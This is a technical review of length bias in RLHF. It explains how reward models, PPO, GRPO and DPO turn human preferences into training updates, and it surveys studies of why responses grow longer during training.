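# Length bias, reward concentration and reward collapse in RLHF of long-form language models

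## How RLHF scores and trains a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model using people's judgements of its responses. People compare responses to the same prompt, a second model learns to predict which one they prefer, and the language model then learns to produce responses that the second model scores highly. OpenAI used the method to train ChatGPT, and most large developers have used it since.

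RLHF fails in familiar ways, especially when responses are long. In *S2T-RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) name three faults: "length bias, reward concentration, and occasional reward collapse". Length bias means that responses get longer without getting better. Reward concentration means that the training signal falls mostly on a few tokens (the word pieces a model reads and writes) or on a few small differences in score. Reward collapse means that the scores settle into the same pattern whatever the prompt, or that the training run itself breaks down. Chen and colleagues observe that careful tuning and regularisation have not eliminated these faults. They blame giving each response a single score, and they propose dividing that score among sentences and tokens. Judging that diagnosis requires knowing where the score comes from and how the training algorithm uses it.

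### The pipeline

The classic RLHF method comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on these with supervised learning, using about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked several responses to the same prompt, and the researchers trained a reward model on the rankings, using 33,000 prompts. Finally, the fine-tuned model wrote responses to 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model towards higher scores. This last step uses no human labels, so the language model trains directly on any errors in the reward model's scores.

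The language model being trained is called the policy because it assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. A frozen copy of the model from the first step serves as the reference model, and a penalty keeps the policy from drifting too far from it.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook updated through November 2026, treats RLHF as one stage of training among several. Developers now also run reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, and many finish by distilling a set of specialist models into one. They still use human preferences where no program can check the answer, mainly for style and for qualities that are hard to measure. The algorithms are largely the same whether the training uses human preferences or checkable answers.

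### From comparisons to scores

InstructGPT's contractors ranked between four and nine responses at a time. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so each ranking produced between 6 and 36 comparisons. The contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, so the data are noisy and a reward model has to predict which response contractors tend to prefer.

The usual statistical tool is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each response y to a prompt x a score r(x, y), and it makes the probability that a person prefers one response to another depend only on the gap between their scores:

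P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

A gap of zero means even odds. A gap of 1 means that about 73% of people would choose the higher-scoring response, and a gap of 3 means about 95%. To build a reward model, developers typically take a language model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, and read that number off at the last token of the response. They then minimise, over all the pairs in the data,

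loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.31 at a gap of 1 and 0.05 at a gap of 3. It never reaches zero, so training can always reduce it slightly by widening the gap, even when the preferred response already scores higher. But the size of the gradient with respect to the gap falls quickly, from 0.5 to 0.27 to 0.05 across the same three cases.

This loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so adding ten points to every response to one prompt doesn't change it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) defines two reward functions as equivalent if the difference between them depends only on the prompt, and shows that equivalent functions imply the same preference probabilities and the same optimal policy. So if a reward model gives 4 to an answer about tax law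 and 2 to a poem, the comparisons give no grounds for ranking the answer above the poem, because nobody compared the two. Developers have to set the zero point by convention. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's researchers shifted the scores so that the answers written by the contractors averaged zero.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between two responses' rewards is the log odds that the higher-scoring response is preferred, and the size of this gap has a large effect on the policy.

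### The objective and its optimum

Training aims to maximise the average score minus a penalty for leaving the reference model behind:

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π is the policy and π_ref the reference model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) over responses sampled from the policy. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy puts more probability on responses that are unlikely under the reference model. The coefficient β sets the weight of the KL penalty. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only near the kind of text it was trained on, and without a penalty the policy may end up producing only a few high-scoring answers.

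This problem has an exact solution. The best policy gives each response the probability

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. The policy keeps the reference model's habits and multiplies each by an exponential in the score. A constant added to every score for a prompt multiplies the numerator and Z(x) by the same factor and cancels, which is why equivalent reward functions share an optimum.

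To illustrate the exponential, suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, one of 100 tokens and one of 300. The reference model writes the short one with probability 0.8 and the long one with probability 0.2, so its responses average 140 tokens. The reward model scores the short one 0 and the long one 1.

| | Factor on the odds of the long response | Probability of the long response | Mean length in tokens |
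|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 1 | 0.20 | 140 |
| β = 1 | 2.7 | 0.40 | 181 |
| β = 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.65 | 230 |
| β = 0.1 | about 22,000 | 0.9998 | 300 |

At β = 0.5 the optimum is a mixture of long and short responses that scores 0.41 on the objective. Staying with the reference model would score 0.20, and always writing the long response would score 0.195, because the penalty cancels most of the extra point of reward. At β = 0.1 the penalty hardly matters, and the optimal model almost always writes the long response, even though a reward gap of 1 corresponds to a prediction that only 73% of people prefer it.

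The calculation does not use length. The policy's responses get longer by the same amount whether the long response got its point for being more informative or only for being longer, so growth in length does not prove that the reward model is biased.

Responses grow on this scale in real training runs. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured mean response length before and after training 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three datasets. It rose from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, a set of open-ended questions, from 203 to 257 on technical questions from StackExchange, and from 59 to 94 on RLCD, a set of synthetic dialogues. The first figure matches the toy example by coincidence. The penalty coefficient was 0.04, so at the exact optimum each additional point of reward multiplies a response's odds by e²⁵, or about 70 billion. A run of ordinary length may stop well short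 of that optimum, which is best read as the direction in which training pushes the model.

Because the score enters as r/β, its scale affects the policy as much as the penalty β does. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, note that multiplying every reward by a constant c has the same effect as dividing β by c. In the toy case, a reward of 5 at β = 0.5 gives the bottom row of the table. Two reward models can therefore rank every pair of responses identically, and so score the same on ranking accuracy, but still produce very different policies.

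### From one score to an update for every token

The formula above treats a response as a single object, but a language model writes one token at a time, and training has to adjust the probability of each. The reward model scores the response only once, at the end. Lambert explains that RLHF usually treats the whole response as one action and applies no discount for time, so the first token counts as much as the last. A response that reaches the length limit is cut off before its end token, and the reward model can score such fragments erratically. The usual remedy is to score only finished responses and give the others a fixed penalty.

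RLHF mostly uses policy-gradient algorithms. The policy writes a response, and the algorithm then raises or lowers the probability of each token in proportion to its advantage, which is how much better the outcome was than expected. If every score were positive, an algorithm that used raw scores would raise the probability of everything the policy sampled, good or bad, and would learn only from differences in the size of the increase. Subtracting from the score a baseline that depends only on the prompt and the text so far leaves the average update unchanged and removes much of the noise.

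Algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate the expectation. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind InstructGPT, trains a separate value model to estimate it, typically about as large as the policy. PPO gives each token a reward of −β log(π/π_ref), and adds the reward model's score to the reward for the last token. The value model takes the response up to a given point as input and predicts the total remaining reward.

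For example, a four-token response might get a final score of 1, ignoring the penalty, while the value model predicts 0.2, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.9 before each successive token. One way to compute a token's advantage is to subtract the prediction before it from the next prediction, or from the final score for the last token. This gives 0.1, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, so the second token gets most of the credit. Another way is to subtract each prediction from the final score, which gives 0.8, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so the first token gets the most. PPO usually blends the two using generalised advantage estimation. In every version, the reward model supplies only one number, and the credit is divided among tokens using the value model's predictions, which it learned to make from the same end-of-response scores.

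PPO also limits the size of each step, so that a single batch of responses is less likely to change the policy too much. It divides a token's current probability by the probability the policy gave it when generating the response. If this ratio is above 1 by more than a set margin for a token with a positive advantage, or below 1 by more than the margin for a token with a negative advantage, the gradient for that token is zero.

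A value model is expensive, and it may not be very good. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, points out that a score on the last token alone makes it hard to train a value model that is accurate at every token. Its alternative, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), does without one. The policy writes a group of responses to the same prompt (64 in DeepSeek's experiments), the reward model scores them all, and the group itself supplies the expectation:

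advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Every token in a response then gets that response's advantage. Suppose four responses score 1, 1, 3 and 3. The mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, so the advantages are −1, −1, +1 and +1. If a response that scored 3 has 300 tokens, all 300 get +1, including any that are padding. GRPO keeps PPO's step limit but moves the KL penalty from the reward to the loss, where it acts on each token separately.

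Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, scores of 1.00, 1.00, 1.02 and 1.02 produce exactly the same advantages as 1, 1, 3 and 3. This discards the scale of the scores, on which the exact optimum depends heavily, so a difference too small to be meaningful can produce as large an update as a decisive difference.

### Training on preferences directly

Direct preference optimization (DPO) dispenses with both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues start from the formula for the optimal policy and solve it for the reward:

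r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

Any policy, in other words, implies a reward function. The toy case shows this in reverse. At β = 0.5 the long response went from probability 0.20 to 0.65 and the short one from 0.80 to 0.35, and 0.5 × [log(0.65/0.20) − log(0.35/0.80)] gives back the original gap of 1. The awkward term Z(x), which sums over every possible response, is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it vanishes from the Bradley–Terry gap. What remains is a loss that involves only the policy, the reference model and the preference pairs:

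loss = −log σ(β log(π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)) − β log(π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected))).

Minimising the DPO loss raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, with larger updates for pairs that the policy's implied rewards rank in the wrong order. DPO takes much less compute than PPO because the policy does not have to generate new responses during training. Each preference judgement still covers a whole response. A response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so a single comparison between two long answers affects the training signal for every token in both.

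## Length bias in reward models

A reward model has a length bias if changing a response's length changes its score while its quality stays the same. Studies often measure the correlation between score and length instead, which is a looser measure. Scores can correlate with length without any bias, and a biased reward model can still rank every pair in a test set correctly, so how to interpret a measurement depends on what the study held fixed.

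### Bias, correlation and taste

Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, treat content and length as separate components of a response and ask how the reward would change if the same content took fewer words. Ordinary preference data can't isolate this effect, because responses with more content are usually longer. So they had a language model rewrite responses to add or remove filler and repetition, and used a classifier to discard rewrites that changed the meaning.

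Correlations between length and reward pooled across prompts are the weakest evidence of length bias. If a reward model gives every recipe a 2 and every one-line answer about a capital city a 0, scores rise with length even though longer recipes score no higher than shorter ones. Scores for different prompts also aren't comparable. Measuring the correlation among responses to the same prompt avoids these problems but still doesn't separate length from content. The longer of two answers to a medical question may score higher because it mentions a drug interaction.

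Lamparth and colleagues formally define length as a spurious feature if, for a given prompt and given values of the response's other features, the expected true reward is the same at every length. Otherwise they call it structurally relevant. In practice length carries some information about quality, so their two-way division may count it as relevant. They also point out that preference data alone can't settle the question. If the longer response in every labelled pair is also the more thorough one, a reward for thoroughness and a reward for word count fit the labels equally well. The two rewards differ only on responses that are long but not thorough, which a policy may start to produce once training rewards them.

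People may also prefer long answers, as Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) expect of annotators in *Loose lips sink ships*. A reward model that learns this preference is predicting its labels correctly. It still has a length bias as defined here, but the bias comes from the labels, so fitting them more closely won't remove it. According to *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025), developers who want automated judges to match people should correct them relative to human preferences rather than in absolute terms. By that standard, a reward model that rewards length only as much as people do is unbiased, though it may still be biased by the standard of quality.

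### One useful fact and two paragraphs of filler

Suppose a reward model scores three answers to a question about how long to boil an egg. The first gives only a time and scores 1.0. The second is better because it adds that eggs take longer at high altitude, and it scores 1.4. The third adds two paragraphs about the history of breakfast to the second answer and scores 2.0.

Comparing the short answer with the padded one reveals nothing wrong. Many people would choose the padded answer for its extra fact, and the reward model also scores it higher. Kim and colleagues' diagnostic rules allow a longer response to win if its content is better. Their automated test replaces one response with a version that has the same content at a different length, then checks whether the ranking reverses (a "preference flip"). Removing the filler from the padded answer cuts its lead over the short one from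 1.0 to 0.4 but does not reverse the ranking, so the test detects no bias.

The bias shows up only when the padded answer is compared with the better answer without padding. The filler adds 0.6 points to the reward, more than the fact does. With a KL coefficient of 0.5, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the padded answer over the unpadded one by e^1.2, or about 3.3. The policy therefore learns to pad even though the reward model ranked the original pair correctly.

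Filler wastes the reader's time, so the padded answer is at best as good as the unpadded one, and a reward model that scores it higher is biased. A lower score may be fair. How much lower depends on how much the filler burdens the reader, which we can't determine by measuring length, but a reward model that scored the padded answer below a wrong one would be penalising length too heavily.

### Reward models in 2023

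Singhal and colleagues trained reward models on the same three datasets they used to train policies. The labels came from human annotators for WebGPT and from upvotes for Stack. RLCD's labels were synthetic, because a model generated the preferred and rejected responses under different instructions, such as a request for unhelpful output. In all three datasets the preferred response tended to be longer, but only slightly. Always picking the longer response would match 55.7% of the labels on WebGPT, 59.6% on Stack and 63.1% on RLCD. The researchers then used these reward models to score sets of eight responses to the same prompt, and correlated score with length within each set. The correlations averaged 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD.

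A slight length imbalance in the labels can produce a strong correlation between reward and length if the reward model learns little else. A reward model that only counted words would have a correlation of 1, but it would match just 55.7% of the WebGPT labels. The reward model trained on WebGPT matched 61.5%, about six points more, so it learned little beyond length. WebGPT had the mildest length imbalance of the datasets and the strongest correlation.

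The correlations alone do not prove bias, since the longest of eight responses may also be the most informative. But if length tracked quality nearly that closely on WebGPT, longer answers would probably win far more than 55.7% of human comparisons, even with noisy labels.

To see how the dependence on length arose, Singhal and colleagues measured the margin for each training pair, which is the score of the preferred response minus the score of the rejected one. They averaged it over several passes through the data, leaving out the first. Most averages were close to zero, so the models had learned little from most pairs. The researchers then grouped the pairs by average margin and checked how often the preferred response was the longer one. It was usually longer in pairs with large positive margins and shorter in pairs with large negative margins, where the model had scored the longer response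 higher. These errors persisted even though the Bradley–Terry loss corrects most strongly for pairs that the model misranks by a wide margin.

Singhal and colleagues suggest that reward models rely too much on a small set of easy examples in which length predicts the preferred response. They tested three changes to the training data. Balancing discards pairs until the preferred response is longer by a given amount as often as it is shorter by that amount. Dropping easy pairs keeps roughly the half of the data on which an earlier model was least confident. Random pairing adds comparisons in which a response to the given prompt is preferred to a response to a different prompt.

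| Training data | WebGPT: accuracy, correlation | Stack: accuracy, correlation | RLCD: accuracy, correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 61.5%, 0.72 | 70%, 0.55 | 80%, 0.67 |
| Balanced by length | 52.6%, −0.13 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 73.1%, 0.62 |
| Easy pairs dropped | 58.8%, 0.67 | 59.5%, 0.31 | 77.2%, 0.57 |
| Random pairs added | 62.5%, 0.35 | 72.6%, 0.37 | 80%, 0.43 |

Dropping the easy pairs barely changed the correlation on WebGPT, where length and confidence had been most closely related. This is evidence against easy examples being the main cause there.

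Balancing the data by length removed the correlation between length and reward on WebGPT and Stack, which is good evidence that the imbalance had caused it. The WebGPT reward model was then barely more accurate than chance, so it had relied mostly on length. Accuracy fell on all three datasets, but balancing also discards data, and the smaller training set could explain some of the loss. On RLCD the correlation only fell from 0.67 to 0.62, so a reward model can give longer responses higher rewards even when its labels don't favour them. One possible reason is that responses written under an instruction to be unhelpful are less detailed as well as shorter. Balancing would leave the reward for detail in place, and since more detailed responses tend to be longer, some of the remaining correlation would reflect content rather than length bias.

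The Stack results show that a reward model can work without relying on length. A policy trained with the balanced Stack reward model wrote 148 tokens on average, compared with 203 before training and 257 with the ordinary reward model. It won 57% of comparisons with the ordinary policy. The judges were OpenAI models, which may favour longer responses, so a win for shorter ones is more convincing. Balancing on RLCD produced a policy that won only 44%. Random pairing lowered the correlation with length on every dataset without reducing accuracy, but it did not reliably shorten the policy's responses, which were almost unchanged at 256 tokens on Stack and rose from 94 to 112 on RLCD.

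Shen and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a reward model trained on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. When they plotted its scores for 4,000 responses from a fine-tuned model against response length, longer responses tended to score higher. They gave no correlation coefficient for the plot and did not hold content fixed, so it supports the correlation but does not show how large the bias is.

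### Reward models in 2025 and 2026

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) reports a test much closer to the definition. The test uses GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, because a solution can grow longer while its answer stays correct. For each problem, it includes an incorrect solution (184 words on average), a correct one of similar length (171 words), and a padded version of the correct one (477 words). An unbiased reward model should pick the correct solution over the incorrect one equally often with and without the padding.

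They tested an older reward model built on the small language model DeBERTa and four newer ones that rank near the top of the RewardBench 2 benchmark. They also measured the correlation between score and length, both pooled across prompts and among 64 responses to the same prompt.

| Reward model | Picks correct solution, unpadded | Picks correct solution, padded | Pooled correlation, RewardBench 2 | Same-prompt correlation, general prompts | Same-prompt correlation, GSM8K |
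|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 0.37 | −0.06 | 0.03 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 0.30 | 0.07 | −0.01 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 0.47 | 0.09 | −0.02 |

The DeBERTa model could not distinguish correct from incorrect solutions of similar length, but it picked the correct one 84% of the time when that solution was padded to be longer, which shows a large bias toward longer answers. The newer models showed the opposite bias. Padding the correct solution lowered their accuracy by 7.5 to 25 points, and AllenAI-Llama-8B fell close to chance. Fein and colleagues attribute this to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for verbose answers. Some penalty for padding is reasonable, but a correct solution with too many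 words should still score higher than a wrong one. The 8-billion-parameter model that wrote the padded versions may also have added mistakes to the working.

Pooled correlations between length and reward would have been misleading for these models. All four newer models have clearly positive pooled correlations on RewardBench 2, so a developer who looked only at those might add a length penalty to a model that already scores padded responses lower. On the general prompts from AlpacaEval, the average absolute correlation was 0.32 when Fein and colleagues pooled the responses and 0.10 when they compared responses to the same prompt.

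The 0.10 figure is the closest current counterpart to the 0.55 to 0.72 that Singhal and colleagues found. The size of the drop is uncertain because the two studies used different prompts and different models to write the responses. But leading open reward models no longer depend on length the way the 2023 models did.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) found a preference for verbosity on open-ended questions. They took 100 questions from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and created pairs of responses meant to differ mainly in length. They rewrote the short responses too, so that the rewriting itself wouldn't affect the result. They tested four reward models and three general-purpose language models, and report a 60.1% preference for the verbose response. However, it is hard to change length without changing content. In their example,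 the short answer says that exercise reduces stress, while the verbose one also recommends jogging or cycling for at least 30 minutes a day and mentions lower cortisol. The 60.1% therefore probably includes some preference for content.

Kim and colleagues found length bias in 47.43% of 49,861 pairs when they tested a reward model based on OpenLLaMA-3B. They had selected pairs in which the preferred response was clearly longer, so this is not the rate in ordinary data. On Chatbot Arena pairs in which people had preferred a much shorter response, a related model agreed with them only 24.9% of the time. That model averaged 48.6% on the first version of RewardBench. Like the DeBERTa and WebGPT models, it relied heavily on length and was poor at judging anything else. Three models are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern is what one would expect if reward models rely on length when they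 can't assess the content.

### Language models as judges

Developers also use generative reward models, language models that compare or grade responses in writing instead of producing a score from a special output layer. Most measurements of length bias in these models come from studies that used them to evaluate responses, not to provide rewards in training.

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested how five LLM judges respond to padding and to added content. In 50 pairs of responses, one was about 2.8 times as long as the other but added no new facts, so an unbiased judge should call a tie. The bias is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer response minus the share in which it chose the shorter one. It was +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. In another 25 pairs, the shorter response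 was a truncated version of the longer one, and every judge preferred the complete response at least 88% of the time. All five judges therefore preferred longer responses when the extra length added content, but three also preferred padded ones. The padding sample is small, and Claude's result reflects a net difference of six pairs. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them.

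Effects are larger in studies that don't hold content fixed. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges preferred the longer summary in about 74% of the pairs they decided, although the winners were only 13 or 14 words longer on average. However, a longer summary may cover more of the article. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares medical answers to the same question under the same judge, controlling for which model wrote them. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a gain of 1.31 places in the ranking, and of 1.66 to 3.00 places in multi-turn conversations. The analysis doesn't control for the content of the extra words, which may matter in medicine.

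Comparing judges with people partly avoids this problem, because both see the same content. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), which covers spoken dialogue, reports a length bias of 17.3% for language models and 12.9% for people. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that length was one of the two features on which their language-model judges differed most from human majorities. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, reports that judges favoured longer responses by an average of 4.7 percentage points more than human annotators did. The difference was 11.3 points for GPT-4o-mini and 9.9 points for Llama 3.3 70B, while Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini favoured longer responses about 2 points less than people did.

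Comparisons that people called ties come closest to holding quality fixed. When a *PRIMEAPE* judge picked a winner in one of these ties, it chose the longer response 68.7% of the time, ranging from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish. Human preferences also varied by language. Hindi annotators comparing responses for relevance preferred the longer one 85.6% of the time, so a reward model that reproduced their choices perfectly would do the same.

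## Why responses grow longer during training

Responses can grow longer during training for two reasons. The reward may favour longer responses, either because the reward model has a length bias or because longer responses really are better. The update rule, which turns rewards into changes to the policy, may also favour length, even when the reward does not. A better reward model would fix only the reward model's length bias.

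### Rewards that favour length

Singhal and colleagues measured how much of the reward gained in PPO training came from length. They sorted responses from before and after training into buckets 20 tokens wide and calculated how much the average reward changed within each bucket. They then averaged these changes, weighted by the number of responses in each bucket, to get the non-length reward gain. If training only moved responses from short buckets to long ones, this gain would be zero, even if the overall reward rose.

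On WebGPT, the average reward rose by 0.82 points, but only 0.02 points (2%) of that gain came from something other than longer responses. That share was 53% on Stack (0.48 of 0.89 points) and 27% on RLCD (0.25 of 0.94).

The rest of the gain does not necessarily come from padding, because an answer that grows by adding a useful fact also moves to a different length bucket. The WebGPT figure is also based on limited data, because responses more than doubled in length and few buckets held responses from both before and after training. A stronger KL penalty kept the lengths closer together, but the share was still only 15%. Stack's share may be higher partly because its responses were already close to the length limit before training, so the policy could gain little by lengthening them.

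Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that depends only on length:

reward = 1 − |length/L − 1|.

The target length L was 156 tokens on WebGPT, 250 on Stack and 120 on RLCD. A response of exactly L tokens earned a reward of 1, and a response half as long earned 0.5. Language-model judges compared the starting model with the resulting policies and with a baseline that samples eight responses from the starting model and keeps the longest.

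| Win rate against the starting model (mean length in tokens) | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward model | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO with the length-only reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Length-only reward, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight responses | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The length-only reward did about as well as the learned one. The judges may favour longer answers, but that can't fully explain the result, because on WebGPT and RLCD the longest of eight responses was longer than the length-only policy's typical output yet won less often. Dropping the KL penalty also made responses longer and less successful on those two datasets. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty discourages repetition, so the policy has to reach its target length with more descriptive text.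 Length-only training may therefore have improved the responses. But because the length-only reward achieved nearly the same win rate, the learned reward model's 58% is not evidence that the policy learned anything more from it.

### Attempts to stop the growth

Singhal and colleagues also tried to limit length by changing PPO while keeping the same reward model. They tested four changes:

- Reward scaling subtracts a running average from each reward and divides by a running standard deviation.
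- A stronger KL penalty raises the coefficient from 0.04 to 0.12.
- A length penalty lowers the reward as the response gets longer, with the starting model's average length as the zero point.
- Omission discards responses more than 24 tokens above roughly that average and substitutes others from the same batch.

| Mean length (win rate against ordinary PPO) | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
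| Starting model | 100 (42%) | 203 (42%) | 59 (37%) |
| Ordinary PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Reward scaling | 128 (49%) | 249 (46%) | 82 (41%) |
| Stronger KL penalty | 120 (45%) | 250 (45%) | 97 (43%) |
| Length penalty | failed | failed | 72 (44%) |
| Omission | 127 (48%) | failed | failed |

The length penalty and omission each failed on two of the three datasets, in that the reward did not rise during training. In every other run, responses were still longer than the starting model's. Singhal and colleagues take the failures as a sign of how much PPO relied on length. If most of the available reward comes from writing longer responses, a policy that can't do so has little reward left to gain.

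Length penalties can also shorten responses too much. In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) added a length penalty to GRPO training on mathematics. Whenever the penalty applied to wrong answers, responses eventually became too short to solve the problems.

*On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025) notes that the KL penalty limits length because it adds up over the tokens of a response. Suppose the policy diverges from the reference model by 0.1 per token. The 130 tokens that ordinary PPO added on WebGPT would then increase the penalty by 0.52 points at a coefficient of 0.04 and by 1.56 points at 0.12. PPO gained 0.82 points of reward, which is more than the first increase but well below the second. But extra text adds almost nothing to the penalty if the reference model would have been likely to write it too. This may be why tripling the coefficient cut the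 average response from 230 to 120 tokens on WebGPT but did not shorten responses on RLCD.

### When the reward favours short responses

If the reward drives the growth, a reward that doesn't favour length shouldn't produce it. The length-balanced reward model on Stack fits this prediction, since the policy trained on it wrote shorter responses than the starting model. PPO training on a harmlessness reward model that Singhal and colleagues trained also didn't lengthen responses. That model's scores correlated with length at about −0.3 among responses to the same prompt, perhaps because refusals are both short and harmless.

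*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) provides a more controlled test, using a learned, continuous score for answers to mathematics problems. The score is biased towards short answers. Among correct responses, the average falls from 0.92 for the shortest to 0.61 for those just below the length limit. The experiment trained a policy at each of four strengths of correction for this bias. From the weakest correction to the strongest, response length changed by −35.2%, −4.2%, +12.8% and +33.6%. The full correction may have overshot, because short answers in this data were also more often correct, and removing the whole length trend from the score would remove some of the reward for being correct.

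In GRPO, too, the reward can determine whether responses grow or shrink. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), responses shrank to almost nothing when the reward depended only on the final answer. When a rubric also scored the reasoning, without a length penalty, responses grew until training became unstable.

Rewarding correct answers can also lengthen responses. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* notes that writing more may slightly raise the chance of success. The extra length is wasteful if the gain is tiny, but it does not come from a biased reward model.

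Singhal and colleagues ran their PPO experiments with TRL, an open-source training library. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, found that the PPO code in TRL and four other projects divides each response's loss by its length, although the PPO formula does not. Singhal and colleagues' runs probably included this division, which can itself lengthen responses, so it may have contributed to the growth along with the reward. The reward must still explain why some of those runs lengthened responses and others did not.

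### Dividing by response length

GRPO adds up the token updates in each response and divides by the response's length, then averages over the responses in the group. If a response has an advantage of −1, each token's update has a weight of −0.01 when the response has 100 tokens, but only −0.001 when it has 1,000. With an advantage of +1, the weights are the same size but positive. Liu, Chen and colleagues object that this favours short responses among the correct ones and long responses among the incorrect ones.

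Suppose a policy writes either a 100-token answer or a 1,000-token answer with equal probability, and both are always wrong and have an advantage of −1. Without division by length, the update pushes both answers down equally hard, and since their probabilities must add up to one, neither changes. With the division, the update pushes the short answer down ten times as hard, so the long answer becomes more likely even though it is no better.

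*Ascent Conditions for Length-Normalized Single-Rollout Policy Updates* (Schwab, 2026) shows that when every response has the same advantage, the update averages zero unless it is divided by response length. With that division, the average update is proportional to the gradient of the mean of 1/length. A negative advantage therefore lowers this mean, which makes responses longer.

Liu, Chen and colleagues suggested that this might partly explain why DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning without supervised fine-tuning, wrote increasingly long responses as training went on. Many researchers had taken this growth as a sign that the model was learning to reason. To test their explanation, Liu, Chen and colleagues built Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), which divides by a constant instead of the response length and no longer divides by the group's standard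 deviation. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

Responses grew with the reward under both algorithms. After the reward levelled off, they kept growing under GRPO but not under Dr. GRPO. On the test problems, the two had similar accuracy, but Dr. GRPO's incorrect answers were much shorter. Much of the late growth was therefore unnecessary for solving the problems. But Dr. GRPO removes two divisions at once, so the comparison does not show that the length division alone caused the late growth.

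Several studies report that incorrect answers are longer than correct ones under GRPO, as *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) does for a small Qwen3 model. This is weak evidence that GRPO causes the difference, because incorrect answers are usually longer anyway. Hard problems need more working and are easier to get wrong. In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) found that incorrect answers were longer across several models. Microsoft's Phi-4, for example, averaged 529 tokens on the MATH500 problems it solved and 1,107 on those it missed.

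The change in length during training is more informative. In *R²PO* (2026), 100 steps of GRPO lengthened incorrect answers from 281 to 295 tokens and left correct ones at 212. This fits the objection, but the change is small and the sample was only 100 problems. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports that a related fine-tuning method produced longer outputs when it trained on incorrect responses as well as correct ones. This also fits, but adding incorrect responses changes much more than the effect of the division.

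### The reply from Fatemi and colleagues

Fatemi and colleagues agree that negative advantages lengthen responses but disagree about why. They point out that a longer response adds terms to the sum as well as increasing the divisor, so the average does not necessarily shrink. They argue instead that a negative advantage lowers the probability of the token that ends the response, making the policy less likely to stop there.

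This argument leaves out the other tokens. A wrong 1,000-token answer has one end token and 999 tokens where the policy continued. The update also lowers the probability of those 999 tokens, which makes stopping earlier more likely. Without the length division, these effects cancel on average when every response has the same advantage, so the end token alone can't explain the growth.

Their experiment is stronger evidence than the argument. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with PPO on four competition problems that it never solved. Every response earned −0.5, so the reward did not depend on length, yet responses grew longer.

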